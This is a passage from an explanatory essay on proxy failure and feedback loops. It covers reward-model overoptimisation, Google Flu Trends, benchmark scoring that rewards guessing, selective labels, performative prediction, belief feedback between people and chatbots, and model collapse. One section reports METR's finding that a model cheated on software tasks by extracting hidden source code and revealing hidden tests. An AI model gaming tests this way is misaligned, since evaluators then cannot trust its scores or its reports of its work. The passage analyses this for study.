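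β d log k.

With four stages, that is about 1.4βd. Fresh labels fix the part of the loss caused by leaving the region where the old labels were collected, but not the part caused by noise. The formula is an extrapolation that the researchers did not test, and it must fail for very large k.

The problem persisted without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted their results, which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape remains uncertain.

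Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain from M comparisons and a divergence budget K is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second term is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K passes that logarithm, further optimisation has nothing more to learn from the data.

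In practice, the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more. More data also adds very little to the gain. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40%.

In the experiments, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from labels supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted square-root curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gain, and a plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%. When the labels were noisy, the logarithm did slightly better for that proxy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and only reweighted or selected existing answers, without training a language model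 on the rewards. Their proof also assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, in which case the gain levels off but never falls. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from proxies that generalize poorly beyond their data.

According to Aouad and colleagues, cautious reward estimates and combinations of several reward models reduce over-optimisation. They also describe a 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy that models an agent searching a very large set of outcomes for the best score. In that model, the search probably ends in catastrophe.

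### Google Flu Trends

A proxy can also fail when nobody is optimising it. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of the current week's visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already compiled this figure, but typically published it two weeks late.

Google Flu Trends' engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and chose the terms that matched best. With so many terms and so little data, some were bound to match by accident. Searches about high school basketball matched because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The engineers removed those by hand, but they could not remove every accidental match. In 2009, when swine flu spread outside the usual season, the system missed it completely. Google revised the model that year and then made few changes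 until October 2013.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) reports that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure.

Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than the usual explanation, that alarming news stories sent healthy people to look up the flu. The news may have contributed, and a forecast can change its own outcome when people react to it. But a panic in one winter cannot explain two years of overestimates, and the system had not made such errors during earlier flu scares. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". Searches for flu treatments, and for ways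 to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the full list of search terms. If this explanation is right, the same number of sick people had begun to produce more searches, while the model still used the old rate.

One week's error predicted the next week's, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. Regular recalibration could therefore have removed much of the error. For example, if the CDC's latest reports averaged 2% of visits and the search estimates for the same weeks averaged 3%, recalibration could have cut the model's next estimate by a third.

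| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data with a seasonal adjustment | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with a correction for recent errors | 0.232 |

Combining the search estimates with CDC data gave less than half the error of the search estimates alone. The combination was also more accurate than the CDC data alone, so the searches still contained useful information. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates of the current week than Google's system did.

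The CDC published new figures every week that could have been used to correct the model, but the model didn't use them. Even recalibration wouldn't have made it track influenza itself, because the CDC's figure is also a proxy. It measures visits for flu-like illness, and many people with a fever and a cough have some other virus.

### Why tests reward guessing

Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, are proxies for knowledge and reliability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues linked models' false claims about birthdays to facts that appear only once in the training text. They argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks makes such falsehoods persist.

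The argument about birthdays uses Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that occur in it exactly once, the next observation has a probability of about 20% of being something new. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthdays it gives only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A guess about one of these birthdays will be right only once in 365 times. A model that fits the text will still state dates about as often as the text does, so it will invent dates for these people.

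Kalai and colleagues state the bound on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability, as

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. With s = 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections reduce the bound from 20% to about 18%.

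The bound relies on calibration, so it does not show that all language models must invent facts. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never do so. Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance in the same way. Kalai and colleagues think it often encourages guessing instead, because developers want high benchmark scores and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong.

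They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so the expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

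The rule removes the incentive to guess when unsure, but it doesn't add to what the model has learned, and it works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training may weaken that match. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which confidence on multiple-choice questions matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. They also admit that a choice between "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" is crude. It treats a small slip like a dangerous falsehood and ignores other ways of expressing doubt, such as giving a season instead of a date.

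This explanation for why hallucinations persist is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, consisting of an analysis of scoring rules and a review of benchmarks. A direct test would be to train a copy of the same model under each rule and compare how often the copies invent facts.

A further objection, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that the framework from an earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), contains no notion of truth beyond membership in the source of the documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its proofs assume that the training text contains only valid ones. In both versions, the theorem describes how well a model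 fits its source, so it applies to truth only as far as the source is accurate.

### How to score a model that cheats

A test score also depends on what the tester counts as a pass. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Cheating made this estimate almost meaningless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

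METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

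Each rule for handling cheating makes an assumption about how passing a test relates to being able to do the work. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as success assumes that any pass shows the model can do the work. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not do. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

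The lowest figure may also be too high, because METR counted any cheating it failed to detect as a success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. The attacks on METR's tests look much more like adversarial Goodhart, whether or not the model can be said to have a goal. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its best rivals.

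## Predictions that produce their own evidence

A weather forecast does not change the weather, so tomorrow's temperature is an independent check on it. Many other predictions have no such check, because people act on them before anyone knows the outcome. If a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default, the lender refuses the loan and never learns whether she would have repaid. If analysts predict that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If a chatbot gives many people the same wrong answer, some of them will repeat it in texts that later train another chatbot.

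In all these cases, the model or forecaster helps produce the evidence that should test its predictions, even though nobody has tampered with anything. The lender's model determines which outcomes anyone sees, the analysts change the outcome, and the chatbot changes what people believe and write. These loops differ enough to need different remedies.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call labels selective when an outcome becomes known only if a decision goes one way. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples, since only borrowers can default and only employees can perform badly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him. It also cites studies which found that testing credit models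 on approved applicants misstates their accuracy for all applicants.

Retraining on the accepted cases can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model multiplies a person's score x by a positive number θ and accepts anyone whose result is not negative. Only people with x = 1 are accepted, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on them therefore pushes θ to the highest value allowed, regardless of how the rejected people would have turned out.

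Predictive policing systems use recorded crime to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to the records. Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, a city has two areas, and an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each area. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the patrol to the area of that colour. If the patrol finds an incident, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

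If the patrol is equally likely to find an incident in either area, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with r red and b black balls, the final share follows a beta distribution with parameters r and b. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area will end up with more than 90% of the patrols, even though both have the same amount of crime.

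If the patrol finds an incident on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Allocating patrols in proportion to incidents would give it 52%. But reaching this limit can take a very long time. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and every day went exactly as expected, the busier area would need about 37 years of daily patrols to reach a 60% share. Over a few years, luck in the first records matters more than such a small difference. A system that always sends the patrol to the area with more records gives one area all the patrols much sooner, because the other area never gets another record.

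Every record in the urn describes a real incident, so checking the records for errors would not reveal the problem. An article from the American Mathematical Society quotes the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac as saying that predictive policing is well named, because it predicts policing rather than crime.

Residents' reports do not depend on patrols, but Ensign and colleagues show that these reports only reduce the effect. Suppose incidents are twice as common in one area as in another. Each day, a resident reports an incident with probability 20% in the busier area and 10% in the quieter one, and the patrol finds one with the same probabilities in the area it visits. The quieter area has a third of the incidents but ends up with only 27% of the patrols.

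The correction counts each incident the patrol finds as 1/p incidents, where p is the probability that the patrol goes to that area. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Suppose the patrol finds incidents on 10% of its visits to either area, but goes to the red area on 80% of days and the black area on the other 20%. In 100 days it will record about 8 incidents in the red area and 2 in the black. Dividing by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 10 for each. Alternatively, the system can keep a random 20% of the records from the red area and 80% of those from the black, which leaves about 1.6 from each. In simulations based on Oakland, California, correcting the input in this way prevented the runaway loop.

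The correction requires a record of how likely the patrol was to visit each area, and none of these probabilities can be zero. If the patrol visits an area on 1% of days, each incident there counts as 100, so the estimate will be erratic. The correction also doesn't account for what officers do when they arrive, such as recording offences in one area that they would ignore in the other.

A lender can use the same method by approving a small random share of the applicants its model rejects. Suppose the model rejects 10,000 people, the lender approves 200 of them at random, and 40 default. Each of the 200 represents 50 rejected applicants, so about 2,000 of the 10,000, or 20%, would have defaulted, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The lender loses money on some of these loans to get this estimate. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines a similar approach to screening job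 applications, in which an algorithm selects some candidates partly to learn about them. Because the study relies on a firm's past records, it too lacks outcomes for candidates the algorithm selects but the firm never interviewed.

A court can't reasonably release defendants at random just to collect data, but some judges are stricter than others, so one may release a defendant whom another would detain. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences to work out what the outcomes of released defendants can show about those who were detained. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge releases 600 people, of whom 60 miss their trial, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 300 people account for 75 missed trials, a rate of 25%. The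 comparison gives no information about the 100 people whom both judges would detain.

Lenders often rely on reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes by extrapolation, reweighting and similar methods. This is easy, but it adds no feedback about the people the lender rejected. It works only to the extent that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar features, and a loan officer may have rejected them for a reason missing from the data.

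### Outcomes that follow the forecast

A lender could find out how rejected applicants would behave by lending to some of them. The problem is harder when the prediction changes the behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this performativity. Such a prediction may be self-fulfilling, like a rumour of insolvency that makes a bank fail, or self-negating, like a traffic warning that sends drivers to another road. The physician who spread typhoid while testing for it had an excellent record because his predictions were self-fulfilling.

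Juan Perdomo and colleagues put the idea into mathematical form in 2020. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people use that model. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about leaves it unchanged:

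θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ).

In practice, developers deploy a model, collect new data, refit the model to them and deploy it again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates the theorem on when this process settles down. It depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. If

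ε < γ / β,

refitting converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If any of the assumptions fails, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Suppose people like a crowd, so that attendance at a yearly festival, in thousands, is

outcome = 1 + 0.5 × forecast.

An event draws 1,000 people when there is no forecast, and each person forecast raises attendance by 0.5. The organisers forecast 1,000 for the next year, and 1,500 come. They refit the model each year, so they next forecast 1,500 and 1,750 come, then they forecast 1,750 and 1,875 come. The forecasts approach 2,000, which would be correct because 1,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 2,000. The remaining distance halves every year because the sensitivity of attendance to the forecast, ε, is 0.5, and squared error has equal strong convexity γ and smoothness β. If each person forecast raised attendance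 by 1.5, the forecasts would grow without limit.

The forecast of 2,000 is correct for a festival whose organisers publish it, but only 1,000 people would have come without it. Someone who only has to order enough food can rely on the forecast. Someone who wants to know how popular the festival is, or whether to publish a forecast at all, needs to know how many people would have come anyway, and the forecast's zero error gives no information about that. Once the forecast stays at 2,000, attendance is 2,000 every year. Those data fit the real rule, but they would fit equally well if the festival always drew 2,000 people whatever the forecast, or if attendance always equalled the forecast.

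An attendance forecast that influences attendance is an awkward case for the idea that feedback from the world keeps a model true. The organisers count attendance correctly, but the forecast has already shifted it toward the predicted figure. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates outcomes with a system in use from outcomes without it, and points out that Perdomo's framework covers only the former and so cannot express the effect of deploying the system.

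Aiming for the optimal model instead of a stable one does not help. Suppose larger crowds are also less predictable, so that attendance varies around its average with a variance of 0.1 times the square of the forecast f. The expected squared error is then

(1 − 0.5f)² + 0.1f².

The total error is 0.4 at the stable forecast of 2, but it reaches its minimum of about 0.29 at a forecast of 1.43. Average attendance is then 1.71, so the lower forecast is too low on average, but its total error is smaller because it keeps attendance low and steady. Training that takes a model's influence into account can therefore reduce the error by changing what people do instead of predicting it more accurately.

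Organisers can measure how the forecast affects attendance by varying it. If they publish 1.9 in some years and 2.1 in others, chosen at random, average attendance will be 1.95 and 2.05. The slope is then 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, and extending the line back to a forecast of zero gives an attendance of 1. Extending the line assumes that it stays straight far outside the range they tried, so it is safer, where possible, to hold out a population unaffected by the prediction. A hospital, for example, could withhold a risk score from doctors for a random group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. If the score helps, the patients in that group miss the benefit. The comparison also fails if the prediction influences the held-out group, and a forecast in a national newspaper reaches nearly everyone.

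Recommender systems combine this loop with selective labels, because users can click only on what the system shows them, and what it shows them may affect what they like. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation that began with an unbiased model of users' interests. Each positive decision by the system raised the probability of a favourable response by 20%, and each negative decision lowered it by 20%. The retrained model learned to predict these responses, and after about 10,000 steps its estimates of underlying interest settled about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for the other. A user in such a loop could keep getting recommendations for things that don't interest her, because she clicked on similar things before.

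Evidence from real platforms is less clear. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites research in which feedback made users' choices more alike and favoured items that were already popular. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments and observational studies that found that recommendations trap people in echo chambers, others that found the opposite, and systematic reviews that reached no firm conclusion.

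### Beliefs that return as data

A chatbot's answers can influence people's beliefs even about facts that no prediction could change, such as the distance between two towns. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with AI systems amplified people's biases. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other, partly because AI systems themselves tend to amplify biases.

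If such people then write, their texts may enter the next training set. Filtering out machine-written text would not solve this problem, which is separate from training directly on a model's own output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. A detector would classify the article as human-written, although its substance came from the model. Writers who all consult the same top search results have a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

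Qiu and colleagues model a group consisting of one language model and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person measures it every round, with independent errors, and tells the model what he now believes. The model combines these beliefs and sends the result back to everyone. People treat it as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those twice. If the model gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the model's a weight of λ₂, the confidence that people express comes back to them after two rounds multiplied by

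(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

When this product is 0.5, a measurement and its echoes together count for at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times the measurement's proper weight. Errors in the measurements then average out, and beliefs converge on the truth. When the product is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a false value with probability 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to bring the product above 1.

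The people in this model never stop measuring the world, but this grounding feedback is outweighed by their own views coming back to them, which they never recognize as their own. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that the model leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI has from other sources. All of these would make lock-in less likely, so the threshold is a poor guide to how easily real users would reach lock-in.

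They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations from a site that gave free access to ChatGPT for a year. If the loop exists, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up after each update to a model trained on newer human data. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users on the main measure. On that measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates, though one of these results depended on the choice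 of measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. A loss of variety also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of truth, since people who correct a shared mistake become more alike too.

Economists have studied how the speed of retraining affects such a loop. In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, each person gets one noisy signal about a fact at the start and afterwards only averages other people's beliefs. The best the group could do is to weight all the signals equally, but people whom many others listen to count for too much. An AI system also averages beliefs and feeds its output a back to everyone:

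a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t),

where m is a weighted average of people's current beliefs. At ρ = 0.9, the system keeps 90% of its old output each round, and at ρ = 0.1 only 10%. With slow updating, some choices of training weights improve the group's final belief across a whole range of plausible social networks. With fast updating, practically none do, because the system mostly takes in beliefs that it has already shaped. It might still help in a network whose structure the designers know exactly. Separate systems for separate communities or topics improved learning at any speed in this model.

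Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider a loop that works through effort instead of imitation. A programmer who tracks down a bug solves her own problem and, as a by-product, adds a little to what all programmers know. An AI system that gives her the solution removes her reason to make the effort, and the public by-product disappears with it. If X is the precision of public knowledge and e the effort each person makes, then

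1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + k eₜ) + Σ².

The constant k converts effort into public knowledge, and Σ² is the rate at which the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. In this model, personal advice is useless without general knowledge (X), so people make less effort as X falls, which reduces X further.

Whether public knowledge, X, can fall to zero depends on how strongly people respond to changes in the benefit of effort. The disutility of effort e is eᵅ/α, so people choose effort in proportion to its marginal benefit raised to the power 1/(α − 1). When X is small, that benefit is proportional to √X. Each period then adds public knowledge in proportion to X^(1/(2(α − 1))) and loses about Σ²X². For small X, the loss exceeds the gain if the exponent in the gain is greater than 2, which happens when α is below 1.25. At α = 1.25, a 1% fall in the benefit of effort reduces effort by about 4%.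 If people respond more strongly than this, a community with too little public knowledge loses all of it, and once the AI's advice is accurate enough, every community does.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that summaries of this result often omit the condition about effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes identical people in each generation, no overlap between generations, and no differences in what people want. This objection is partly valid. If even a small fixed share of people went on learning for its own sake, they would keep adding to public knowledge, so X could not stay at zero, though it could still fall a long way. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves show that some knowledge survives if AI systems can generate their own useful data.

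They cite evidence that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell as people turned to AI, and that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute. This supports the first step of their argument, that people contribute less in public, but not the eventual collapse. A policy summary from the MIT Stone Center nevertheless derives from the model a temporary moratorium on such AI systems, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. This remedy is drastic given that nobody has measured the size of the effect it is based on.

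Some measurements suggest that the loop through beliefs has been mild so far. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 19 studies with 61 effect sizes, in which AI use made people's ideas slightly but statistically significantly more alike. The effect was stronger in narrow tasks than in open-ended ones. Groups that mix people and AI systems may resist the loop better than groups of AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites a story-rewriting experiment in which groups of AI systems lost variety, while groups that included people balanced variety and creativity better. Most of this research measures variety, not accuracy, and one-off studies cannot show what many rounds of retraining would do.

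Held-out populations are hard to arrange for beliefs, because people who never use a chatbot still read what its users write. Developers can at least record when each text was written and what its author had consulted, if they know. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials in which a browser extension alters chatbots' answers for some users. Users can also correct copied beliefs themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy beliefs from an AI system that tracked the population's average belief. Easy copying did not make the population better off in the long run, because fewer people did the learning that kept the copied beliefs accurate. That changed when people whose copied belief failed could learn for themselves. This correction works only when people notice that a belief has failed, and they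 are more likely to notice a wrong distance on a road trip than a wrong date in a biography.

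## What happens when model output replaces observation

Someone who gets a wrong distance from a chatbot may still discover the error by driving the road, but a model that trains on another model's output has no such check. In a closed loop, the first model learns from observations, and each later model learns only from the output of the one before it. After the first model, no error signal depends on the facts, so mistakes can enter at every step and nothing in the loop can identify them.

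Researchers call the result model collapse, but define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under four of them, a model collapses when its population risk (its average loss on real data) rises catastrophically, rises at all, grows without limit over the generations, or stops falling in the usual way as training data increase. The other four concern the range of the model's output: its variance shrinks towards zero, rare cases vanish, distinct kinds of case vanish or blur together, or things appear that never occur in real data.

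Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define model collapse differently. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a series of image models on a mixture of real and generated faces. The error had doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the original researchers considered this collapse because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing.

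### How a category disappears

Suppose a model only has to reproduce how often each kind of weather occurs. Each generation draws 1,000 reports from the previous model and adopts the shares it finds. The model can represent any set of shares exactly, so the only source of error is chance in the sample. If hail has a true share of 0.001, the sample should contain one report of it on average. The probability that it contains none is

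(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The next model then gives hail a probability of zero, and so does every later model, because a model never generates an outcome to which it assigns no probability. A kind of weather with a 10% share will almost certainly appear in a sample of this size.

Yet the expected share of hail stays the same. If its share in generation t is pₜ, the next sample of M reports contains Mpₜ cases on average, so

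E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Hail disappears from 37% of such loops in the first generation, and in the other 63% its average share rises to about 0.0016. After ten generations it has disappeared from about 84% of loops, and in the rest its average share is about six times the true one, so a model that still includes hail is probably also wrong about how common it is.

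Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that every such loop ends with a single category. Each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so one loop in a thousand would end up predicting only hail. They call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

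Early collapse can be well advanced before it shows up in a general measure of variety. One such measure is the probability that two random draws from the model differ. With samples of size M, this probability falls on average by a fraction 1/M per generation, or 0.1% when M is 1,000. After ten generations it has fallen by only about 1%, although most categories as rare as hail have disappeared.

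Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time until one category remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. For two equally common categories and samples of 1,000, it is about 1,400 generations. But the formula cannot hold when the entropy is high. Each item in a sample copies the category of some item in the previous sample. If we trace 1,000 items back, their lines of descent merge into one after about 2,000 generations on average, and by then only one category remains, however many there were at the start. Schaeffer and colleagues are still right that nobody would ever train enough models to reach total collapse with samples the size of the available text, which they put at around a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

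Developers can also cause this loss deliberately to make a model forget private information. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) keep real data for some categories and let the model generate the rest of its training data. If 100 of every 1,000 training examples are real ones from those categories, the expected share of everything else falls by a tenth each generation, and after 22 generations it is less than 10% of its starting value.

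To remove information from a language model, Scholten and colleagues sample several answers to a sensitive question, favour one that differs from the original answer, train the model on it and repeat. They also train the model on other questions in the ordinary way to preserve its remaining abilities. In tests on fictitious data, this method removed information with less damage than existing methods. They use "collapse" to mean that the output's variance vanishes, not that the model becomes less useful. Their method also shows that training on real data protects only the knowledge and abilities those data cover.

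### How an average wanders off

Now suppose the model estimates an average temperature. Temperatures follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which the model already knows. Each generation draws M temperatures from a bell curve centred on the last estimate and takes their average as the new estimate. That average misses the centre by a random amount with variance σ²/M. The misses are independent, so their variances add up, and after t generations the loop has added an error with variance

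tσ² / M.

With M = 1,000, the typical added error is 0.1σ after 10 generations and σ after 1,000. If σ is 5 degrees, the model is typically off by about 5 degrees after 1,000 generations. By then the loop has drawn a million temperatures. The same number of real measurements would have determined the average to within about 0.005 degrees. The survey *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) reports the same linear growth in test error for fully synthetic loops.

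Usually a model has to estimate the spread as well. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in this case, the expected squared distance between the model and the truth grows without limit, and the model's variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows without limit because the mean wanders, while the shrinking variance contributes only a limited amount.

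The two results are consistent. In a typical run, the variance shrinks, so the estimated mean takes smaller and smaller steps until it settles. The expected distance keeps growing only because of rare runs in which the variance becomes very large. For large samples, half of all runs end with the estimated mean more than about 0.8σ from the true mean. A larger M slows the drift but does not bring the final estimate any closer.

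For this reason, *Context Collapse* (2026) prefers results that hold with probability 1 in a single run to results about averages over many runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) takes the same view, because a developer trains one series of models and never sees the average. It defines a loop as collapsed if the final parameters are almost certain to be at least some fixed distance from the right ones.

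Finite samples cause all the error in these two examples, and Shumailov and colleagues regard them as the main cause in general. They name two other causes. The model class may be too limited, as when a single bell curve has to describe temperatures that cluster around one value in winter and another in summer. On its own, this limitation adds error only once, because the next bell curve can copy the first one exactly. Training may also miss the best available model, even with unlimited data. The three causes can compound. For example, an overfitted model may assign high probability to a region where real data rarely fall, and the next generation will then learn from samples taken there.

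### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which they divided into blocks of 64 tokens. The model wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. The researchers repeated this for nine generations, in five runs.

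They measured performance by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. On real test text, the original model scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after it. Models trained on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse, so they needed about 0.7 to 0.9 more bits to encode each token. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

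Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some text that the original model would never have produced.

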